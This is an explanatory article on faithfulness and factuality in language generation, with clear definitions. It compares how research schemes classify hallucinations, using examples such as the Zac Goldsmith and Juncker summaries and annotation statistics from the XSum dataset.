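# Faithfulness and factuality in language generation: two kinds of hallucination, and whether unsupported content can be useful

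## What do "faithful" and "factual" mean?

Faithfulness and factuality are two standards for judging text that a language model has written. A statement is faithful if the material that the model worked from supports it, and factual if it is true. Many statements meet both standards or neither, but some meet only one. For example, a summary of a news article can add a true detail that the article doesn't contain, which is factual but not faithful. It can also faithfully repeat a mistake that the journalist made. Anyone who counts a model's errors has to decide which standard to use.

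### Writing from a source

Faithfulness is a relation between a text and its source, so the term applies to *conditional generation*, in which a model receives an input (the source) and produces a text that depends on it. In summarisation the source is the document being summarised, and in translation it is a sentence in another language. In data-to-text generation it is a table or a set of database records. For example, *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) had models write reports of professional basketball games from statistics such as points, rebounds and shooting percentages. When a chatbot answers questions from a company's documents, those documents are the source.

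Story writing is different. It is open-ended generation, and there a model has to make things up, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out. ("Abstractive" summaries are in the summariser's own words, as opposed to sentences copied from the document.)

Researchers train and test summarisation systems using *reference summaries*, also called gold summaries, which are human-written texts that a dataset treats as the correct answers. XSum, the dataset that Maynez and colleagues used, pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with a single sentence. Journalists wrote these sentences as introductions to their own articles rather than as summaries. The dataset treats the introduction as the summary and the rest of the article as the document, so the summary can contain facts that are not in the document.

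This matters because of how models learn from such pairs. For a source *D* and a reference summary with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, training usually adjusts the model so as to raise

log *p*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *D*) = Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁, *D*).

Training with this formula teaches the model to assign a high probability to each word of the reference, given the source and the preceding words. The formula has no term for whether *D* supports the word. If a journalist added a fact to the reference from memory, training also pushes the model towards producing that fact, whether or not the article supports it.

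### How "hallucination" widened

Unsupported or untrue output is usually called hallucination. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a perception without any outside stimulus, and it had a more positive sense when it entered computing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces that use to computer vision, where researchers took advantage of hallucination to fill in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution image.

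In work on text, "hallucination" meant a fault from early on, but not always the same fault. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy trained a small neural network on Wikipedia pages, and its output included a web address that does not exist. "The model just hallucinated it," wrote Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The network had no source document, so the fault could only be that the address was not real. Two years later, Wiseman and colleagues used the word for a line in a report generated from a table of data about a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets. The report had the Rockets winning "in front of their home crowd", but the game took place in Salt Lake City. The line was both false and unsupported by the table, so they did not have to say which fault the word referred to.

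Translation researchers defined hallucination only in relation to the source text. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". In an example from *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), a German line about everyone's basic right to choose an occupation freely becomes "the privacy of any other claim" in English, followed by more of the same. The English is a hallucination because it does not translate the German, and it would be odd to ask whether it is true.

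Maynez and colleagues extended the source-based sense to summarisation and made it strict. They define a summary as hallucinated if it contains any text that the source document does not support, even if that text is correct.

When chatbots arrived, most people questioned them without supplying a document, so the answers could be checked only against facts about the world. Meta's help page for its BlenderBot 3 chatbot, quoted in a reader's comment on Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022), explained hallucination as the bot confidently saying something untrue. The Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023 (University of Cambridge, 2023) and added a definition for artificial intelligence, "it produces false information", as quoted in The Next Web's *AI is transforming the English dictionary* (2023). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations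 as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its example is a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher.

Both the older and newer senses are still in use, often without a label. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) find no consensus definition in the research literature, and note that the share of papers that define the term at all has been falling since 2021. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question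 answering might not, because it is true. In another of their examples, a company announces that a new method "reduces hallucinations by 40%". That figure means little unless we know which definition was used to count them.

### Four combinations

Using a separate word for each property avoids the problem. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent with and truthful to the provided source, and factuality as being based on fact, by which they mean world knowledge. Some authors instead treat the source itself as the fact, which makes "factual" and "faithful" synonyms. When world knowledge is the standard for factuality, the two properties are independent, so four combinations are possible.

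One BBC article can illustrate nearly all of them. Maynez and colleagues print it alongside summaries from five systems. It reports that Zac Goldsmith, a member of parliament, has won the Conservative Party's online primary with 70% of the 9,227 votes and will run for mayor of London. His main rival is likely to be Sadiq Khan of the Labour Party, and Boris Johnson, the current mayor, will step down "next year".

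| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The article supports it** | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | *Invented example:* the article misprints Goldsmith's year of birth as 1957, and the summary repeats it |
| **The article does not support it** | The election is the "2016" election (a *true addition*) | The candidate is "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" (a *false addition*) |

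The top left cell is the complete output of one of the five systems, a dull sentence with no errors.

The top right cell needs an invented example because the real article correctly gives Goldsmith's year of birth as 1975. If the BBC had printed "1957" instead, a summary that repeated it would be faithful to the article but factually wrong. It is debatable whether the summariser would be at fault, since it would have reproduced the article accurately.

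Both entries in the bottom row come from a single sentence. A system built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT model summarised the article as "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. There was no Conservative MP of that name. The year is right, although it does not appear in the text of the article. The journalist's own introduction, which serves as the reference summary, also includes it. The grid sorts individual claims, and one sentence can have claims in several cells. Maynez and colleagues therefore had annotators mark the particular words that the article did not support. These annotators judged truth for the summary as a whole, so one false claim made it non-factual even if other details, such as the year here, were correct.

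Whether "2016" is unsupported is also less clear than it looks. Maynez and colleagues count paraphrases as supported, along with anything else a reader could infer from the document. The article says Johnson will step down "next year", so a reader who knew that the BBC published it in 2015 could work out the year of the election, but a reader with only the undated text could not. Whether "2016" is an addition therefore depends on whether the publication date counts as part of the source, and somebody has to decide that before the labelling starts.

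Maynez and colleagues call added content that is true a "factual hallucination". The phrase fits their definitions, but it is easily confused with "factuality hallucination", which later surveys of large language models use for nearly the opposite, output that is false or unverifiable.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

A claim can lack support because it contradicts the source, which researchers call intrinsic hallucination, or because the source doesn't address it, which they call extrinsic hallucination.

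An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents material in the source. Another of the five systems began its summary of the Goldsmith article with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but it describes him as a likely candidate for the job, not a former mayor.

An *extrinsic hallucination* adds material from outside the source. A third system wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP, the UK Independence Party, because Goldsmith hoped to win over some of its supporters, but it doesn't contain the name "Nigel". The name presumably comes from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time. "2016" is also extrinsic.

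Definitions of intrinsic hallucination differ slightly between papers. Maynez and colleagues include any misrepresentation of the document, even one that doesn't contradict it. Ji and colleagues require a contradiction, and give a clearer example in which the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. The phrase about Khan is debatable by that stricter test, since nothing in the printed parts of the article rules out that Khan had been mayor earlier. According to Liu and colleagues, the stricter definition became standard.

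*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) puts the division into logical notation, where *R* is the text that serves as the standard and *c* is a single claim. *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*. This is close to logical entailment, where the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts *c*. A claim is faithful if *R* ⊨ *c*. The standard case of intrinsic hallucination is a claim for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*. If neither holds, the claim is extrinsic. "*R* contradicts *c*" is a much stronger statement than "*R* does not support *c*", so the two should not be confused.

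The three relations are between a claim and a text, and they don't depend on whether the claim is true of the world. An extrinsic claim can therefore be correct. For example, "2016" and "Nigel" are both extrinsic, but only one of them is factually wrong.

Less obviously, an intrinsic hallucination can also be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States but never connects the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary combines material from the document into a true claim that the document doesn't make. An intrinsic hallucination can be true even when it contradicts the source, as it would be if a summariser corrected the misprinted birthday from 1957 to 1975.

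### Error, harmless extra or merit?

Three of the four cells in the grid are fairly easy to grade. Nobody objects to supported truths, and hardly anybody defends "Zac Goldwin" in a news summary. A repeated misprint can at least be traced to the person who made it. Researchers disagree about the true addition. "2016" might be an error, because the task was to summarise this article and the year is not in it. It might be a harmless extra. Or it might be a merit, since a later reader would probably like to know which election the story was about.

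Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether hallucinations in a summary are acceptable, but argue that they are if they make the summary better and it remains factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They reason that people draw on what they already know when they summarise. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect some understanding of that audience.

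Ji and colleagues grant that a true addition can make a text more informative, but they report that researchers mostly treat such additions with caution. Summarisation and data-to-text generation leave very little room for unsupported content, whereas an open-ended chat partner gets more latitude because it also has to be engaging. The worry is that readers may be unable to check the additions. Someone who has only the Goldsmith article can catch the error in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" by reading carefully, but can't tell that "2016" is right and "Zac Goldwin" is wrong, because the article contains neither.

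## How are hallucinations classified, and do the schemes agree?

Since Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, other researchers have proposed at least half a dozen schemes. All of them count a summary as containing a hallucination if it contradicts its source and is also false. They differ over text that is faithful to its source but false, or true but unfaithful to its source, and some use the same word for opposite things.

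An example from *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) shows most of the differences between the schemes. The paper prints part of a BBC article about asylum seekers in which a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament. A model's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gives neither the title nor the first name, but both were correct. The title is a clearer example of a true addition than the "2016" in the London election summary, because a reader who knew that article's date could have worked out the year.

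### Factuality and faithfulness hallucinations

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) presents a frequently cited scheme with two classes of hallucination, divided into five types.

| Class | Type | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality hallucination | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
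| | Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction |
| Faithfulness hallucination | Instruction inconsistency | The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question |
| | Context inconsistency | A passage says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary says it rises in mountain ranges |
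| | Logical inconsistency | The model reduces 2*x* + 3 = 11 to 2*x* = 8, then concludes that *x* = 3 |

A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. A factual contradiction conflicts with known facts. The model may name the wrong entity (Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell) or the wrong relation (saying Edison invented the light bulb, when he improved on existing designs). A factual fabrication can't be confirmed, such as a claim about a Parisian tiger when there is no evidence that one ever existed. Huang and colleagues also count overclaims as fabrications, such as the statement that people widely credit the Eiffel Tower with starting the green architecture movement.

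A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, from the material the user supplied, or from the model's own reasoning. This definition is broader than the one used in summarisation research, which covers only departures from the source document. In this scheme, answering a question with "Paris" when the user wanted the question translated is a faithfulness hallucination, even though the answer is true and there was no source document.

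Huang and colleagues replaced the intrinsic/extrinsic division because researchers had designed it for particular tasks, such as summarisation, and language models now handle a much wider range. People mostly ask them open-ended questions, where the errors are mainly factual, and expect them to follow instructions. There is a good case for the change, because when the user supplies no document, the model has nothing to contradict, and under the old division every statement it makes is extrinsic, including the correct ones.

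But the older terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", describe how a statement departs from its source, whereas the newer ones, "factuality" and "faithfulness", describe which standard it fails. A researcher could use both divisions at once. Cossio (2025) includes both in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* and notes that faithfulness hallucinations often overlap with intrinsic ones. Huang and colleagues dropped the older pair, so they have no separate category for a statement that adds to the source without contradicting it. Their main example of context inconsistency, about the Nile, is a contradiction, but they also use the term when a model associates nursing with women and the context doesn't mention gender. By that precedent, Juncker's title is also a context inconsistency, in the same category as the Nile error.

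Other papers have adopted the scheme, some with changes. The surveys *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang et al., 2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) use its two classes. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps both but makes logical inconsistency a third class. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) organises a benchmark by all five types, using the original survey's definitions.

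### Conflicts with the input, the context and the facts

The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) classifies hallucinations by what they conflict with.

An *input-conflicting* hallucination deviates from the user's instructions or from material the user provided. In one example, the user asks for a summary of a paragraph about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model calls the friend Lucas. A *context-conflicting* hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the commissioner of the National Basketball Association begins with Adam Silver, the commissioner at the time, but a few sentences later refers to "Stern", Silver's predecessor. A *fact-conflicting* hallucination contradicts established world knowledge or can't be verified by it, as when a model names the wrong mother for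 King Afonso II of Portugal.

The three types fit fairly well into the two classes of Huang and colleagues. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) notes that fact-conflicting hallucinations are factuality hallucinations and the other two types are faithfulness hallucinations. However, the two schemes define "context" differently. Huang and colleagues use it to mean what the user supplied, so the Hill/Lucas error is a context inconsistency. That error is not context-conflicting for Zhang and colleagues, who use "context" to mean what the model has already written. The switch from Silver to Stern is context-conflicting in their scheme, and its nearest equivalent in Huang and colleagues' scheme is logical inconsistency.

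Zhang and colleagues treat unsupported additions as input-conflicting. They gave LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji". They call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination because the paragraphs never mention that detail. They don't discuss whether the answer was correct. Juncker's title would count as input-conflicting for the same reason.

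Researchers disagree about whether statements that nobody can verify are hallucinations. An idea for a research paper, for example, can be sensible without being checkable. To have a clear standard, Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, but they add that hallucinations are not always harmful.

Models have had difficulty sorting real cases into the three types. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* gave several models exchanges that contained a hallucination and asked which type it was. The best, Gemma-3-27B, reached a weighted F1 score of 69.92%, and the worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, reached 17.04%. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Most models did best on fact-conflicting cases. These were small models even in 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models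 could do.

### Separating hallucination from factuality

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject both schemes. Ziwei Ji also led the 2022 survey that popularised the intrinsic/extrinsic division. They argue that the terms "factuality hallucination" and "fact-conflicting hallucination" merge two different problems. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the user's input. Factuality is correctness judged against an outside authority, so a factual error is not in itself a hallucination.

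They illustrate this with questions about the Summer Olympics:

- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024, the date of the example, this is false, because Paris had since hosted them. It matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination.
- A model says that the latest Games took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is a hallucination because nothing in the training data supports it.
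- A user supplies a document which says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. In the words of Bang and colleagues this "may be factual, but hallucinated".

One reason to separate the two problems is that they have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it won't know any more. Giving it up-to-date documents improves its factuality. Another reason is that people may disagree about what is true of the world, whereas the training data is, at least in principle, a fixed set of texts.

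Whether a statement counts as a factual error can depend on the date. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* includes, as an example of a factual contradiction, the statement that 19 member states of the European Union use the euro, and its annotation gives 20 as the correct number. The number was 19 until Croatia joined in 2023 and 20 until Bulgaria joined in January 2026. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, a model trained on text from 2022 would give a false answer in 2026 without hallucinating. *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), attaches a time to its standard of world knowledge, so annotators at least know which year's facts to use.

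In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues hold that a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Huang and colleagues describe a model that credits Edison with inventing the light bulb because its training data repeats the mistake. They classify this as a standard factuality hallucination, but under the *HalluLens* definition it is not a hallucination. That definition therefore does little to help a user decide whether to believe the answer.

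Outsiders also can't usually inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and by asking about things that don't exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. These substitutes are sensible, but in practice they still involve checking the answers against an outside source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the separation and uses the *HalluLens* tasks.

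### "Factual hallucination" and "factuality hallucination"

Cao and colleagues, like Maynez and colleagues, use "factual hallucination" for additions that are true, and their example is Juncker's title. They call an addition "non-factual" if it is false or if a search finds nothing to prove or disprove it. A "factual hallucination" is therefore nearly the opposite of what Huang and colleagues call a "factuality hallucination", which is content that fails the standard of factuality.

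Papers use the term "factual hallucination" in opposite senses. Li and colleagues use it for output that is factually incorrect. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, defines "factuality hallucination" as a contradiction of established facts, but its annotation instructions label such answers "factual hallucination". *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, uses "factual hallucination" as Cao and colleagues do, for unsupported details that are true. If a developer reported that 30% of a system's hallucinations were factual, this would mean under Cao and colleagues' definition that 30% of the unsupported details were true, and under Li and colleagues' definition that 30% of the hallucinations were false statements about the world.

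The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Maynez and colleagues defined it only in relation to the source document. In Huang and colleagues' description of the older scheme, neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify an extrinsic hallucination. By that definition, Juncker's title is not extrinsic, because any encyclopedia confirms it. *HalluLens* defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data and counts anything the input doesn't support as intrinsic. The title is therefore extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but intrinsic in *HalluLens*.

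### Deriving the categories from logic

The schemes so far rest on definitions in ordinary language, which leave room for this kind of drift. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, tries to derive the categories from logic. The starting point is data-to-text generation, where the input is a set of facts and the task is to express all of them. For a restaurant *x*, the input might be:

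Type(*x*) = Restaurant ∧ Food(*x*) = Italian ∧ Price(*x*) = Low

In an earlier analysis, Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner say that a text contains a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the input, and an omission if the input doesn't follow from it. "*x* is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" has a hallucination, because the input doesn't mention vegetarian food. "*x* is an Italian restaurant" has an omission, because the price is missing.

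These two questions can't distinguish "*x* is a veggie restaurant" from "*x* is an affordable Norwegian restaurant". Both get the verdict "hallucination and omission", although only the second contradicts the input. The intrinsic/extrinsic division separates them, but it groups "*x* is a veggie restaurant" with "*x* is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" as extrinsic, even though the first leaves out most of the input and the second keeps all of it.

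van Deemter combines the two approaches by adding a third question, which is whether the input implies that the output is false. This gives five cases. The same cases arise with numbers, for example when the input to a weather report says that the temperature is above 22°C.

| Does the output follow from the input? | Does the input follow from the output? | Result | Restaurant | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
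| Yes | Yes | Well matched | "an affordable Italian restaurant" | "above 22" |
| Yes | No | Output too weak | "an Italian restaurant" | "above 21" |
| No | Yes | Output too strong | "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | "above 23" |
| No | No | Independent | "a veggie restaurant" | "below 25" |
| No | No, and the input rules the output out | Contradictory | "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | "below 22" |

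The output "*x* is Italian or not" is true whatever the input says, so it is an extreme form of "too weak". The output "*x* is a veggie steak restaurant" is an extreme form of "too strong" because it contradicts itself, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the input.

The scheme is more precise than its predecessors, but it concerns only whether the output matches the input. Van Deemter acknowledges that real-world truth "has not been a consideration". The output "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" therefore counts as too strong even if the restaurant really does serve only vegetarian food. A sentence that calls the restaurant Norwegian is likewise contradictory, even if it is true and the database is wrong.

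This analysis proved hard to apply to real texts. In a pilot study, van Deemter and colleagues asked experts to apply it to commercial advertisements. Some advertisements contained details that weren't in the input but were very likely given what was, and it was unclear whether to call these hallucinations. Others contained lines such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The researchers encouraged annotators to overlook such lines, because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. Van Deemter admits that this replaces the question of whether the text follows from the input with whether it is likely to be true.

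A summary only partly fits the scheme. It should follow from its source, but the source should not follow from it, because a summary is meant to leave things out. The sentence about Juncker doesn't follow from the article, imply it or contradict it, so it is "independent". The scheme gives this label both to a helpful job title and to completely irrelevant text. Van Deemter points out that "The cat is on the mat" would also be independent of the restaurant data, because logical relations don't capture what a text is about.

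Open-ended questions provide no obvious input to compare the answer with. One could treat everything that shaped the model's answer, including its training data, as the input, which is close to what Bang and colleagues do. But van Deemter notes that such an input would tend to contain contradictions, and in classical logic every possible output would then follow from it. Researchers would need a non-classical logic that tolerates contradictions. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring support from only some part of the training data, but then a claim and its denial both count as supported when the data contains both.

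### Defining hallucination relative to a reference world

Liu and colleagues, whose Sherlock Holmes example showed two research communities disagreeing about one answer, don't choose between source and world. Their definition leaves the choice open and requires evaluators to state it. An evaluator has to specify:

- a *reference world* *W*, which settles what is true for the task and can be a document, a database, a game or the real world;
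- a *view function* *V*, which picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input *x* and available to the model;
- a *conflict policy* *P*, which says which source of information wins when two disagree;
- a *truth function* *T*, which rates each claim *c* in the output as true, false or unknown, given *W*, *P* and *x*.

If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in an output *y*, then

*y* hallucinates if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C*(*y*).

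In one of their examples, an article reports that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. The article is the reference world. The model sees all of it, and under the conflict policy no outside knowledge can override it. A summary says that TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion. The revenue figure is true, but the claim about expectations is false, so the summary contains a hallucination.

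In another example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film with no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues rate the claim about the capital as false and the claim about the population as unknown, the third value, because no document gives a figure. The reply counts as a hallucination because of the claim about the capital. If it had contained only the claim about the population, it would not have counted as one, although the model plainly made the figure up.

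The same gap appears when the definition meets a true addition. Take the claim that Juncker is President of the European Commission. Three choices of reference world give three ratings:

1. If the reference world is the article and the evaluator leaves open whatever it doesn't mention, the claim is *unknown*, so it is not a hallucination.
2. If the evaluator treats the article as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false, the claim is *false* and is a hallucination.
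3. If the reference world includes general knowledge, the claim is *true* and is not a hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues count the title as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues say that their framework covers earlier definitions, including that one, but it can do so only with the second choice. In their TechCorp example, they describe the article as "a complete and authoritative description", which may be meant to signal that choice. The example doesn't test it, though, because both false claims in the summary contradict the article. Elsewhere they say that a claim that can't be evaluated should be marked unknown or ambiguous, not automatically treated as a hallucination, which points towards the first choice.

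The first choice also misses false additions, which makes it poorly suited to checking summaries. If the summary had wrongly called the president "Jean-Paul Juncker", the article alone couldn't show that the name was wrong, and the rating would again be unknown. One remedy is to count every unsupported claim as a hallucination when the task is tied to a source. Valjakka and colleagues do this in their "faithfulness" criterion, under which a single unsupported claim is enough to make an answer a hallucination. Their separate "factual-correctness" criterion covers claims that are untrue or contradict the reference.

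Liu and colleagues accept that their framework leaves some choices to evaluators, and that policies for handling conflicts between sources can be subjective. The framework is useful because it shows where those choices are. Evaluators can settle the dispute over Juncker's title without arguing about the word "hallucination", because the dispute is about the reference world and how to treat claims it doesn't address.

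### One true addition under each scheme

Kim and colleagues instead classify wrong answers by whether rephrasing the question corrects them. They put the same question to a model in several wordings that add no hints. If any version produces the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know it was Noah's ark. If none does and no answer expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". If none does but some answers are "I don't know", Kim and colleagues don't count the error as a hallucination.

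This distinction could help developers, because rewording may fix an illusion, while fixing a confabulation probably requires new information. But the distinction applies only to incorrect answers, so a correct job title can't be either type.

The table applies each scheme to the words "European Commission President". Several papers don't discuss such a case, so their entries follow from the paper's definitions or closest example.

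| Scheme | Label for the title | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic; "factual hallucination" | Yes, but acceptable if it improves the summary |
| Cao and colleagues | "Factual hallucination" | Yes, and possibly beneficial |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness hallucination (context inconsistency) | Yes, going by the example of the nurse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting | Yes, going by the example of the temple |
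| Li and colleagues | None, unless the instruction to summarise rules out additions | Depends on the instruction |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Yes |
| van Deemter | Independent of the input | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Unknown, false or true | Only if the evaluator treats the article as complete |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Unsupported but true | Yes for faithfulness, no for factual correctness |
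| Kim and colleagues | None | No |

Most of the schemes count the title as a hallucination, but they agree less than this suggests. Three of them give it a label that also covers contradictions of the source. A reader told only that a summary contained an "intrinsic", "input-conflicting" or "context inconsistency" error would reasonably assume that the model had got something wrong. Only the schemes from Maynez and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Valjakka and colleagues have a standard way to record that an addition is both unsupported and correct.

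### Do the two classes overlap, and do they cover everything?

The same error can be both a factuality and a faithfulness hallucination. Cossio imagines an article which states that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary which says that the agency rejected it. Cossio uses this as an example of both an intrinsic and a faithfulness hallucination. The word "rejected" also makes it a factuality hallucination, because the agency did approve the vaccine.

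Longer answers can combine more types of hallucination. Li and colleagues find all three of their classes in one reply to a request to describe Joe Biden's achievements as president. The reply wrongly gives 2020 as the year Biden took office. It then introduces a record of his time in office but describes tariffs during Donald Trump's term, which is incoherent and doesn't answer the request.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic question-answering errors, handles mixed answers by labelling individual stretches of text. It labels 58.9% of them as factual contradictions, 27.4% as context inconsistencies and 11.1% as factual fabrications. This works when one answer contains several separate errors, but it can't help with "rejected", a single word that fails both standards. An annotator who may choose only one label has to ignore one of the failures. The simplest solution is to give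 each claim two labels, one for whether the source supports it and one for whether it is true, as in the grid of four combinations. Belikova and Rykov separate the two standards this way.

Whether the two classes cover every hallucination depends on how broadly a researcher defines the term. They include statements that are false, unverifiable, contrary to the source or unsupported by it, which account for most complaints. *HalluTruthQA-4K* adds a further class for nonsensical or irrelevant replies. Li and colleagues add "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it by faulty reasoning or without any basis in its training data. They argue that such a model is right only by luck and can't be relied on next time. This is a reasonable worry, but the answer contains no error, so nobody could detect the problem by reading it.

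The schemes also disagree about omissions. If a user asks when Biden took office and whom he defeated, and the reply gives the correct date but leaves out the opponent, Li and colleagues call it a mild faithfulness hallucination. Zhang and colleagues list incompleteness as a separate problem from hallucination, and their example is a model that gives only two of the four steps for changing a flat tyre.

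## How often do summaries, including human-written ones, go beyond their sources?

In XSum, the dataset that researchers have studied most closely, human-written summaries went beyond their sources about three-quarters of the time, and so did summaries from models trained on them. Maynez and colleagues found this in 2020 by having people compare 500 of XSum's BBC articles with summaries from four models and with the journalists' own introductory sentences, which XSum uses as its human-written summaries. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers went on using the human-written sentences to train and score newer systems.

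### What the annotators found

PTGEN was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article. TCONVS2S was a convolutional network that also received information about the article's topic. TRANS2S was a transformer trained only on XSum. BERTS2S was also a transformer, but it started from BERT, a Google model already trained on a large amount of general text. Maynez and colleagues left out the GPT-based system that invented "Zac Goldwin" because its automatic scores were poor.

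Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They marked any words in the summary that the article didn't support and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore every other aspect of quality. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked the same word.

In a second round, three annotators judged whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as factual only if all three said it was.

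| Summaries from | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists (references) | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% | 23.1% | Not checked |
| BERTS2S | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| PTGEN | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| TCONVS2S | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| TRANS2S | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Agreement between annotators was good. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 to 0.73 for hallucination and 0.88 to 0.91 for truth. The hallucination figures are also conservative, because a word counted only if all three annotators marked it. The second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries, while the table counts only about 1,530 as hallucinated, presumably because one annotator's mark was enough to send a summary to the second round.

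The journalists misrepresented their articles much less often than the models did, but they added information that wasn't in them more often than any model. By the counts in the paper's appendix, each annotator marked between eight and nine words of the average reference as extrinsic, and the average XSum reference is only 23 words long. Annotators found few problems with the writing itself: no repetition, and incoherence in 0.8% of the references, compared with 20.3% of PTGEN's summaries.

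### Why XSum's references look so bad

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, created XSum because models could do well on earlier news datasets by copying sentences. They wanted summaries that answered the question "What is the article about?" in one new sentence. BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 seemed to already have such summaries, since each opened with an introductory sentence that was labelled in the page's code and therefore easy to separate from the rest.

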